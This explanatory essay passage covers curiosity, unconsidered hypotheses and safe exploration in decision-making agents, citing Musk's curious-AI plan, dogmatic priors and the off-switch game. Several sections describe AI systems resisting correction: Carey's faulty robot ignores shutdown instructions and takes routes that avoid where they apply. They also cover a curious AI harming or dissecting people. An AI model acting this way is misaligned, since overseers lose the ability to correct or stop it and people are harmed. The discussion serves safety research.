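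These results support the use of curiosity by agents with limited foresight. They don't show that curiosity is better than calculating the value of information exactly, which is a much harder standard. The rule also compares rewards directly with amounts of learning, so the designer has to choose the units. Counting rewards in pence instead of pounds would make the animal explore less.

A designer who adds a curiosity bonus wants the program to explore as a means to some other goal, but the program may come to value exploration for its own sake. Yudkowsky thinks evolution gave people their taste for novelty in a similar way. An AI could therefore acquire terminal curiosity during training, even if no sufficiently capable agent would choose to give itself that trait.

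### Would a curious AI preserve humanity?

Elon Musk has proposed giving AI terminal curiosity as a safety measure. In July 2023, he said that his company xAI would train its models to be "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He thought such an AI was "going to be pro-humanity" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity".

He defended the idea again in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said an AI trying to understand the universe would find it "much less interesting to eliminate humanity than to see humanity grow and prosper". He compared Earth with Mars, which he loves but finds "kind of boring" because it has only rocks. He also said that these were probabilities, not certainties, and that he didn't expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves.

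Patel objected that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would make room for only slightly more robots, many of them identical, while the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some humans when they use few resources. But it doesn't show that the AI would leave them most of the Earth or care how well they lived.

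Scott Alexander made this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also learn more efficiently by dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest. Once it had learned what it could from happy people, it might study something else.

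In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also from the material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares raise an objection similar to Patel's. They argue that even if an AI were interested in minds, it could almost certainly build more fascinating ones than humans from the same matter and energy. Musk's reply about scope has some force here, since an AI that valued variety might want humans as well as its own creations. But it might be satisfied with a detailed record of humans.

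The critics also doubt that anyone could give an AI the right kind of curiosity. Astral Codex Ten suggests that an AI rewarded for exploring jungles and distant moons might come to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which it could achieve most easily by emptying the solar system. Or it might prefer random noise to people because noise is more complex. The entropy-seeking agents in the grid behaved similarly. An information-seeking agent would avoid that mistake, but it would still have no reason to care whether the people it studied were happy. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a forum reply to Musk, argues that instilling maximal curiosity would be about as hard as instilling good values.

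In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the case of xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after its developers instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. This is good evidence that developers can't reliably predict what an instruction will do. It is weaker evidence about Musk's plan, because instructing a system to speak bluntly is very different from training it to be curious.

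Alexander agrees that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, but he doesn't consider it a complete safety plan. He would prefer to start with an AI that follows orders. Its owner could then tell it to be as curious as possible, and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, whereas an AI with curiosity as its own terminal goal might continue.

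## Why can an agent not price evidence about hypotheses it has not considered?

An agent calculates the value of evidence by averaging over the hypotheses it already has, so it can't value evidence for any others. This limits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a capable agent doesn't need curiosity because it can calculate which facts are worth learning.

### The iron in the stream

In the ore example, the paperclip-maker considers shallow volcanic ore (H1), deep ore (H2) and shallow ore from a river (H3). Suppose the truth is a fourth hypothesis, H4, that it has never thought of. Under H4, rain has washed nearly all the iron out of the hill and into the stream below, where it lies as magnetic black sand. The paperclip-maker would do far better to dredge the stream than to dig. The payoffs are again in thousands of paperclips.

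| Method | H1 (probability 0.4) | H2 (0.4) | H3 (0.2) | H4 (not considered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open pit | 100 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| B: shaft | 60 | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| C: dredge the stream | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The machine could find out by dragging a magnet through the stream. But under H1, H2 and H3 there is no iron in the stream, so the machine is certain that the magnet will come up clean. A clean magnet would not change the machine's probabilities, and it would still dig the pit, which it values at 76. It therefore values the test at 0. If dragging the magnet uses up even one paperclip's worth of steel, the machine should not run the test.

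Now suppose the machine had thought of H4 and given it a probability of 5%, scaling down the others in proportion. The test would then be worth 0.05 × (500 − 10) = 24.5. This is more than the 20 we calculated earlier for perfect information, because that figure was a limit only on the value of evidence about the original three hypotheses.

Even if somebody else drags the magnet and shows the machine that it is covered in iron, the machine may learn nothing. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the result, which is 0 here, so it gives no answer. A more cautious machine might allow, under each hypothesis, a 1% chance that the magnet will pick up stray iron, such as an old nail. Bayes' rule then gives an answer, but the wrong one. The result was equally likely under all three hypotheses, so their probabilities stay the same and the machine digs the pit.

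In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a moth released in Australia in the 1920s to control an invasive cactus. They imagine a conservationist who wonders only whether the moth will eat the cactus. It doesn't occur to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself, so she has reason to test it on the cactus but sees no reason to test it on anything else. The real moth did eradicate the cactus, but some similar introductions ended badly.

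### Not considering a hypothesis and ruling it out

The machine treats the magnet exactly as it would if it had considered H4 and given it a probability of zero. But as Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, an agent that gives an event zero probability is certain that it won't happen, and would bet everything it owns against it. An agent that is unaware of the event, by contrast, has no opinion about whether it will happen. Offering the paperclip-maker a bet on iron in the stream would make it aware of the possibility.

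Economists have found this state of mind hard to model. A standard model lists all the ways the world might be and specifies which of them the agent can rule out. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) describes a 1998 theorem by Eddie Dekel and colleagues, which shows that under some plausible conditions an agent in such a model must either be aware of everything or know nothing. Later models avoid this by giving the agent a shorter list than the modeller's. The agent can still reason perfectly about everything on its list, as it does in *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024). Better reasoning about the hypotheses it already has would therefore not help the paperclip-maker find H4.

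### Learning from the wrong set of hypotheses

If an agent's hypothesis set is *misspecified*, meaning that it doesn't contain the truth, more evidence can make the agent more confident of a falsehood rather than alert it to the problem.

Suppose an agent thinks that a coin lands heads either 20% or 70% of the time, and that these are equally likely. In fact it lands heads 50% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. After 100 flips, a typical result is 50 heads and 50 tails, so the odds are

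$$3.5^{50} \times 0.375^{50} \approx 800{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

The agent is now almost certain that the coin lands heads 70% of the time. A coin like that would produce 50 heads or fewer only about once in 45,000 runs of 100 flips, so the result is good evidence that the agent is wrong. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses the agent has considered, and a 20% chance of heads explains the result far worse than a 70% chance does.

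Suppose the agent can pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next flip is heads. It expects to gain 0.10 from each ticket but loses 0.10 on average. It would stop buying only if its probability for the 70% hypothesis fell below 80%, which would take 13 tails in a row. Seeing the results of up to 12 more flips is therefore worth nothing to it, because no result would change its decision. Seeing 13 is worth almost nothing, because it thinks the chance that they will all be tails is about one in 4.4 million. The agent will keep buying tickets and see no reason to examine the coin.

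Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied where an agent's beliefs end up in such cases. He showed that, under certain conditions, they become confined to a particular subset of its hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a more general result, that beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. If $P_0(x)$ is the true probability of an observation $x$, the divergence of a hypothesis $H$ is

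$$\sum_x P_0(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P_0(x)}{P(x \mid H)}.$$

This is the extra surprise, in bits, that an agent would have on average if it believed $H$ instead of the truth. For the coin, it is about 0.126 bits per flip for the 70% hypothesis and 0.322 for the 20% one. The difference of 0.196 adds up to 19.6 bits over 100 flips, and $2^{19.6}$ is again about 800,000.

The agent does not always settle on the hypothesis numerically closest to the truth. If the coin landed heads 44.5% of the time, which is nearer to 20% than to 70%, the agent would still end up believing 70%.

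Berk also showed that beliefs may never settle. If the agent considers only that a coin lands heads 30% or 70% of the time, and the truth is 50%, both hypotheses are equally far from the truth. The agent's odds change only with the difference between the number of heads and tails it has seen. After thousands of flips, it will usually be almost certain of one hypothesis, but with enough further flips it will become almost certain of the other.

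An agent that also chooses what to do can be just as unsettled, because its choices affect the evidence it sees. If a furnace works worse the longer it stays at one setting, an agent that considers only "hot is better" and "cold is better" may keep switching, because using either setting produces evidence for the other. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, note that such agents' actions sometimes never settle. Bervoets, Faure and Renou argue that an agent whose hypotheses may all be false can benefit from departing from Bayes' rule.

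### A hypothesis that means "something else"

Adding a hypothesis for "none of the above", which the philosopher Abner Shimony called a *catch-all* in 1970, does not give an agent enough information to value evidence. The paperclip-maker could give the catch-all a probability of 5%, but to work out the value of the magnet test, it would also need to know how likely each result would be, and how well each method would work, if none of its specific hypotheses were true.

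Suppose the agent guesses that the magnet would probably come up covered in iron, and that the pit and the shaft would each yield 50. A magnet covered in iron would then convince it that none of its three hypotheses is true. But it still values the test at 0, because it would have no better method to switch to. It has never thought of dredging the stream, and nothing in the catch-all would lead it to.

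The remedy works better for the coin. Suppose the agent gives "some other frequency" a probability of 1% and, under that hypothesis, treats all frequencies between 0 and 100% as equally likely. The usual 50 heads in 100 flips are about 760 times as likely under this hypothesis as under the 70% one, so the probability of "some other frequency" rises from 1% to about 94%. But the agent can do this only because it already knows what the alternatives look like. If the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, the same agent would conclude that it was an ordinary fair coin and miss that every flip is predictable.

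Many philosophers also doubt there is a reasonable way to choose a probability for a true catch-all. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) quotes several of them, including Wesley Salmon, who called the probability of the catch-all utterly intractable. Kyle Stanford, who studies the history of science, has argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence as well as the ones they accepted. His argument is a reason to give the catch-all a substantial probability, but it doesn't supply a number for any particular case.

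Shimony's own solution was to calculate probabilities only within the set of hypotheses under investigation. The paperclip-maker could then say that *if* one of its three hypotheses is true, H1 and H2 are equally likely. This is more honest than claiming that one of them must be true. But if the machine bases its decisions on these conditional probabilities, it again values the magnet at 0.

Steele and Stefánsson object that an agent can't have a clear idea of *all* other ways the world might be, since by assumption it can't describe them. They add that some agents don't realise they are overlooking anything, and a general theory should cover them too. De Canson replies that the usual arguments against catch-alls are unfounded. On her view, an agent that thinks of a new possibility has divided up something it already believed in vaguely. In her example, someone given a wrapped book wonders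 whether it is a novel or poetry. If he then learns about short stories, he has picked out one part of "some other kind of book".

This dispute matters less for what a rational agent should investigate than for what it should believe. Even if de Canson is right that an agent can reasonably have a degree of belief in "something else", the agent can't estimate the value of a particular test until it has some idea of what the test might reveal.

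### Changing one's mind after a new idea

The theory of *growing awareness* asks how an agent should revise its probabilities once it has thought of a new possibility. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed the best-known rule. When ordinary evidence eliminates a hypothesis, its probability passes to the remaining ones in proportion to what they already had. Their rule does the opposite, taking probability proportionally from the old hypotheses to make room for the new one. If $P$ is the agent's probability before the discovery and $P^+$ is its probability afterwards, then for any two of its old hypotheses

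$$\frac{P^+(H_i)}{P^+(H_j)} = \frac{P(H_i)}{P(H_j)}.$$

Suppose the paperclip-maker thinks of H4 and gives it 10%. The probabilities of the other hypotheses fall from 40%, 40% and 20% to 36%, 36% and 18%. But, as Schipper points out, the rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. The value of the magnet test depends almost entirely on that number.

| Probability given to H4 | Value of the magnet test |
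|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9 |
| 5% | 24.5 |
| 10% | 49 |

If the test uses up 10 units of steel, the machine should run it at 5% but not at 1%, and the rule allows either.

There are also cases where the old ratios should change. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a man who sees his partner entering his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which hadn't occurred to him. This should make him think an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, even though he had already considered both. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible in the more limited setting Karni and Vierø had in mind.

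Schipper shows that a very slight doubt about one's original probabilities can make the rule appear to fail. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in one set of probabilities and 10% confident in another, and always acts on the most likely set. It then thinks of a new possibility, and there are ten equally plausible ways to extend the first set but only one way to extend the second. Each extension of the first set gets 9%, and the extension of the second gets 10%. The agent therefore switches to the extension of the second set, and the ratios between its probabilities change even though it followed the rule when extending each set.

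All of this applies only after the agent has had the new idea. Karni and Vierø give the example of Columbus, who presumably allowed for reaching India, turning back or sinking, but could not have allowed for a new continent. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø (2016) consider agents that expect to discover something they can't yet imagine. They show how an agent's choices can reveal the probability it gives to such a discovery and how good or bad it expects the discovery to be. That describes an agent that already has such expectations, and doesn't tell the paperclip-maker what to expect or that it should look in the stream. (The next section considers what an agent can do before it has the idea.)

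### Considering everything a computer could describe

A more ambitious remedy is to start with every hypothesis a computer program could express. Ray Solomonoff proposed this for prediction in the 1960s. In one version, each hypothesis gets a weight of $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it, so simple hypotheses start out more likely than complicated ones. AIXI, the ideal agent that inspired Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, uses such weights to choose actions. Such an agent would give H4 some probability from the start and would have considered dredging too.

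No real machine can do this because AIXI is uncomputable, which means that no program can work out all its choices, however long it runs. A practical version would have to approximate the calculation or consider fewer hypotheses, and might then leave out H4 again.

A machine with unlimited computing power could still fail to investigate. A program's length depends on the programming language, so the choice of language affects the initial probabilities. That choice hardly matters for prediction, since changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that it can matter enormously for an agent that chooses actions.

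They construct what they call a *dogmatic prior*. (A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent starts with.) Let $\pi$ be any computable policy, such as digging pits for ever, and let rewards range from 0 to 1. The construction has three steps:

1. Take an ordinary mixture $\xi$ of all the hypotheses.
2. Define a hypothesis $\nu$ that makes exactly the same predictions as $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ predicts a reward of 0 for ever.
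3. Give $\nu$ and $\xi$ starting weights in the ratio of 1 to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number.

As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so nothing it sees can change the ratio of their probabilities. It believes that departing from $\pi$ would be worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, so it keeps to $\pi$ whenever it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent is permanently about 99% sure that any departure would be a disaster, and will accept almost any other outcome to avoid one.

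Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. If $\pi$ gets only every third digit right, a dogmatic AIXI will follow it and get an average reward of 1/3, although guessing at random would get 1/2. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to.

The dogmatic machine has considered H4 and may even think that the magnet could reveal something useful, but it neglects the stream because the machine is almost certain that going near the stream would end all paperclip production.

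Such a prior is contrived, and Leike and Hutter say we should regard the programming languages behind it as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One suggestion is to require that a short program can translate between the chosen language and some standard one, but this doesn't exclude every dogmatic prior. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a program in the standard language needs only about 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one, and the translation in the other direction can also be short if $\pi$ is simple. The theorem shows that including every computable hypothesis isn't enough to make an agent explore, though it doesn't show that a sensibly designed agent would behave like the dogmatic one.

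*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding a separate tendency to explore can reduce the problem. Leike and Hutter agree, but warn that one such agent has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### When correction is a form of evidence

The same weakness affects a proposal for keeping AI systems under human control. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a robot that is unsure whether its planned action would be good for a person. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

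Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the person knows which is true, she will switch the robot off exactly when the action is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot should wait, because her decision is evidence worth 4 more than acting immediately. If she makes the wrong decision with probability $m$, waiting is worth $6 - 10m$, so the robot should still wait if she is wrong less than 40% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also allows for human irrationality and points out that the game covers any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a person.

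The robot accepts correction here for the same reason the woman with the umbrella looks at the forecast. But correction is useful to it only if its hypotheses include one in which the person could be right to switch it off.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which this condition fails. A person has one of two equally likely preferences, $\theta = 0$ or $\theta = 1$. A safe action is worth 1 to her, and a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 or −50. One time in ten, the robot's programmers have made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$, which is 2 or 54. A robot with this fault takes the risky action whatever it believes about $\theta$. In 5% of all cases the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, so the person loses 50. These cases lower her average result by 2.5, and the others can't make up for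 this because the most she can gain is 2.

Carey then adds a shutdown instruction that the person can give after the robot has started on the risky course but before any harm is done. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot thinks that continuing is worth either 2 or 54, so nothing the instruction might reveal about $\theta$ could make it stop. The robot does not consider the hypothesis that its formula is wrong, and therefore gives the instruction no value.

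If the programmers instead force the robot to obey the instruction, the person can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. She then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will take any route it can find that avoids the point where the instruction applies. Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large enough reward would make a working robot shut down too.

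An earlier proposal had the robot obey for a trial period while it checks how well it predicts the person's instructions. If it predicts badly, it concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. Carey describes a robot that would pass this check and still go wrong. The person always chooses the better of two actions, but the robot can't tell them apart and treats them as one, so it predicts her choice perfectly throughout the trial. Once it starts making its own decisions, it performs the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every later instruction to do so.

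These games are invented, and Carey chose their errors to make his point, so they don't show how often real systems would fail this way. They do show that the theorems about the off-switch game depend on the assumption that the robot has the right model. A robot kept safe only by its uncertainty would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, which Carey considers computationally intractable. He would rather have a small, simple shutdown mechanism that works even if the rest of the system contains serious mistakes, and a robot with no incentive to remove it.

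## What can an agent do about hypotheses it has not considered?

The simple shutdown mechanism that Carey favours would limit the damage from a robot's false assumptions, but it wouldn't help the robot replace them. Researchers have proposed several methods that might help with this, or that at least make an agent safer while its assumptions are still false.

### Checking whether the data look surprising

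In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed that scientists combine Bayes' rule with a check on the whole set of hypotheses. The agent works out how probable each possible result was before it looked, averaged over all its hypotheses. It then adds up the probabilities of all the results that were no more probable than the one it got. If the total is tiny, it should suspect that none of its hypotheses is true.

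An agent that thinks a coin lands heads either 20% or 70% of the time expects about 20 or 70 heads in 100 flips. If it sees 50, Bayes' rule makes it almost certain of the 70% hypothesis. But even under that hypothesis, results at least as improbable as 50 heads have a total probability of about one in 50,000, so the agent has good reason to doubt both hypotheses.

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that good Bayesian statisticians already work in a similar way. They fit a model, use it to simulate new data, and look for differences between the simulated and real data. The agent with the coin would simulate many runs of a 70% coin and find that hardly any produced as few as 50 heads. Gelman and Shalizi see this as closer to Karl Popper's idea of falsifying theories than to Bayesian updating, since a model can fail the check before anyone has thought of a better one.

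The check doesn't supply a better model, and it can miss a problem if the agent looks at the wrong feature of the data. An agent that mistakes a strictly alternating coin for a fair one will see nothing odd in 50 heads out of 100. It would notice the pattern if it counted the switches between heads and tails, because it would find 99 instead of the 50 or so expected from a fair coin. But checking more features also raises the chance of a false alarm. An agent that runs 20 independent checks and flags any result with a probability below 1% will have at least one false alarm about 18% of the time.

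Checking also works only on evidence that the agent already has. Suppose somebody showed the paperclip-maker a magnet covered in iron, a result that had a 1% chance under every hypothesis it considered. A check would give it a mild warning, while Bayes' rule would give it none. But the machine values the magnet test at 0, so it would never have run the test on its own. To find such evidence, it has to run some experiments that aren't worthwhile by its own calculations.

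### Choosing experiments at random

In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman used simulated scientists to compare ways of choosing experiments. Each simulated world was a statistical pattern with 2, 10 or 30 clusters and 20 or 100 measurable properties, which could stand for an alien species' height, brain size, memory and so on. In an experiment, an agent fixed the value of one property and observed others. Its theory was a small neural network that compressed each observation into three or six numbers and used them to approximate the original. A network that small could not reproduce such a world exactly, so the agents' hypotheses were misspecified.

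Each group of five or ten agents shared data or theories and made 300 observations. An agent trying to confirm its theory looked near an earlier observation that the theory explained well. One trying to falsify its theory looked near an observation that the theory explained badly, and one trying to settle a disagreement looked where its predictions differed from another group member's. Some agents looked for whatever was least like their earlier observations, and others chose at random. All except the random agents began with ten random observations, then made one choice in ten at random.

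Dubova and colleagues measured each theory's error in reconstructing the data its owner had collected and, separately, 10,000 new samples from the whole world. The table shows how much each strategy's error differed from the random strategy's, averaged across 9,060 simulations. Lower numbers are better, and the units have no meaning outside the model.

| Strategy | Error on the agents' own data | Error on the whole world |
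|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |

The agents that tried to confirm their theories were the best at explaining their own data but the worst at explaining the world. Their observations were similar to each other and easy to explain, so they had no way of noticing this. The novelty-seekers collected varied observations, but too many of these were atypical. Giving each agent up to 100 random observations beforehand didn't change the ranking. In a separate set of simulations, novelty-seeking did about as well as random choice at first, but fell behind once a group had made 40 to 60 observations.

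The difference between the strategies came mainly from which data the agents collected. Ordinary overfitting, in which a theory follows the quirks of its data too closely, seems not to be the main cause, since groups that explained their own data better than average also tended to explain the world better.

In *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea on four established models of human behaviour, including one of how people choose between gambles. For each test, a program treated one of these models as the truth, chose 500 experiments in batches of ten, and fitted a standard statistical model to the results. Choosing experiments where two models disagreed did worse than random choice in all four cases. Falsification did worse in three, but reduced the error by about 2% for the gambles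 model. Musslick and colleagues call random choice a valuable heuristic when the truth is unknown.

They suggest that the other strategies failed because they sampled too narrow a range of experiments. Another strategy chose experiments whose outcomes the fitted model was least sure of. Its results varied just as little, but it matched random choice in three of the four cases, so narrow sampling can't be the whole explanation.

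### What would a random experiment be?

In *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, a post on Gelman's blog, Jessica finds random sampling appealing but asks how anyone could do it. To choose at random from a range of experiments, a scientist first has to decide what the range includes, and that decision already involves a theory. Likewise, the paperclip-maker can pick at random from a list of tests, but it will never drag a magnet through the stream unless that test is on the list. So random choice helps with tests that an agent can describe but sees no reason to run.

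A reader of the post also objected that scientists want useful accuracy and will give up some useless accuracy to get it. This matters a great deal for an agent with a goal, because the simulations scored theories on their accuracy about the whole world. A paperclip-maker would want to score theories only on differences that affect its digging, and random experiments might then look much less attractive.

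Another reader objected that falsifying a theory means working out what would refute it, which is different from looking near observations it explains badly. Musslick and colleagues' version partly answers this objection. Their program searched all the possible experiments for those predicted to produce the largest model errors, and it still usually did worse than choosing experiments at random.

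As a compromise, Jessica suggests explicitly defining a limited range of cases and sampling from it. Her example comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. To study overconfidence, a researcher might ask people whether Rome or New York is further south. This is a trick question, since Rome is warmer but further north. A fairer study would draw pairs at random from all the world's large cities. A reader described a similar problem in economics. Believers in a standard theory of how people play games kept finding that it worked, while doubters kept finding that it failed, because each side picked games that suited its view. This led to the idea of testing the theory on randomly selected games.

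Dubova replied that she and her colleagues had expected falsification and disagreement to do best, and that others had defended these strategies only with verbal arguments. The journal *Collective Intelligence* published the study in February 2026 under a title ending "Can random experimental choice lead to better theories?" According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), Dubova thinks it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

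### Designing experiments for a model that may be wrong

An agent can also plan its experiments to allow for mistakes in its model. Suppose the paperclip-maker has 12 trials to learn how a furnace's output depends on its temperature. If it is sure the relationship is a straight line, it should run six trials at the lowest temperature and six at the highest, because this gives the most precise estimate of the slope. But if output is 60 at both ends and peaks at 100 in the middle, it will conclude that temperature makes no difference.

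If it instead runs four trials at each end and four in the middle, it will find the peak. But if the relationship turns out to be a straight line, the typical error in its estimate of the slope will be about 22% larger than with the first plan.

Box and Norman Draper found in 1959 that when an experimenter fits a straight line to what may be a curve, the best plan is usually close to the one they would choose if they ignored random error and considered only the possible curve. Sabina Sloman and colleagues (2022) found that when an agent chooses experiments for the information it expects from them, this way of choosing distorts its estimates more the worse its model is. The distortion is smaller for models that allow for more random noise.

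These designs protect an agent from errors that someone can describe beforehand, such as modelling a curved relationship as a straight line. Someone planning furnace trials would not learn from these designs that the stream contains iron.

### Exploring without end

A more ambitious aim is to build an agent that is *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in every environment a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as the best policy could do from the agent's position at that time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent with this guarantee will be destroyed or incapacitated in a dangerous environment.

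They first show that the agent must keep trying everything. Imagine that it has opened a certain valve ten times, with no benefit, and will never open it again. There is a possible world that is exactly like the real one until the valve opens for the eleventh time, and then gives the highest possible reward for ever. Nothing the agent has seen rules this world out. If the agent were in it, it would miss that reward for ever, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It therefore has to open the valve again, and the same argument applies after 11 attempts or 11,000. (The proof assumes that the agent isn't already getting close to the highest reward all the time.)

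If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000. In the long run, it is certain to be destroyed unless destruction stops being possible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer be destroyed *incapacitated*, because an advanced agent that can't destroy itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too.

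Asymptotic optimality allows this because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its present position. An agent trapped in a hole is behaving optimally if nothing it could do would make any difference.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He thought it very unlikely that he could fly and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

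Exploring at random less and less often doesn't avoid the problem either. An agent that explores on turn $t$ with probability $1/t$ may never learn about events that become exponentially rarer, so it loses the guarantee.

AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis, has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent that has two actions. The first gives a reward of 0.5 every turn. The second has a 50% chance of never giving any reward. Otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown turn and 1 every turn from then on. The agent gives each turn's reward 90% of the weight of the one before. On a scale where getting 0.5 every turn forever is worth 0.5, trying the second action on the first turn is worth about 0.59. But if the agent tries it on turn 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never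 give a reward. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent gives up for good. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never give up.

### Leaving the exploring to a mentor

They propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor, who could be a person, choose its actions. Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does and what follows. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. Its safety depends on a mentor who can be trusted not to do anything disastrous.

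Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, add caution to the agent's own choices. Their agent keeps hypotheses, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%. It scores each policy by its expected reward under the kept hypothesis that is worst for that policy, then picks the policy with the highest score. It defers to the mentor if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy scores 0.

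They prove that such an agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The event can be anything within a broad class, and the designers don't have to describe it to the agent. For any such event, some hypothesis agrees with the truth until the event occurs and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. No evidence before then can make this hypothesis less probable relative to the truth. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps the hypothesis on its list and avoids the event.

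Let $w$ be the agent's initial probability for the truth, and let $c$ be the initial probability of the disaster hypothesis divided by $w$. The chance that the agent never causes the event first is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

If $w$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.1, the designers need $\beta$ to be 99.999% for this chance to be at least 99%. If the agent first watches the mentor act until $w$ has risen to 0.5, a $\beta$ of 99.95% is enough.

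Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior relied on a very similar hypothesis, which kept the agent from useful exploration. Here the hypothesis provides the safety, but it can also keep the agent from doing useful things, because the theorem covers welcome events as well as disasters. A sufficiently pessimistic paperclip-maker would probably not poison the river, even if its designers had never thought of poison, but it would probably not dredge the stream either unless the mentor did so first.

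Even so, the agent can outperform its mentor at things the mentor already does. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

The "unknown unknowns" in the paper's title are failures that the agent's designers can't specify. The agent still needs one of its hypotheses to be true, so Cohen and Hutter let it consider an enormous number. They acknowledge that the full calculation is intractable, and hope that approximations will keep some of the benefits.

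### Hypotheses that leave things open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 for agents that are too simple to describe their world completely. An ordinary hypothesis has to give a probability to every observation. In their theory, a hypothesis is roughly a *set* of probability distributions, and the agent doesn't assume any of them is more likely than another.

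For example, an agent might have to predict a sequence of binary digits in which every second digit is 0 and the rest follow a pattern too complicated for it to represent. Any ordinary hypothesis it can form will be wrong about those other digits. The hypothesis "every second digit is 0" is true because it makes no claim about them.

The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst case the set allows. If a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 40% and 60%, and may vary from flip to flip, a ticket that pays 1 for heads is worth at least 0.40. The agent will buy it for 0.35 but not for 0.60. It avoids the losses of the agent that was sure of 70%, even though it never learns the exact chance. If it has several hypotheses of this kind, it can give each a probability and learn which ones fail. Under suitable conditions, it will eventually do at least as well as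 a true hypothesis guarantees.

In the football example, worst-case reasoning led the agent to pay to avoid a bet it had planned to take, and so to refuse to look at a coin. Kosoy and Appel's rule for updating is designed to prevent such reversals. Under this rule, the agent records how much it would have gained if events had gone differently, so that its later choices still fit its original plan.

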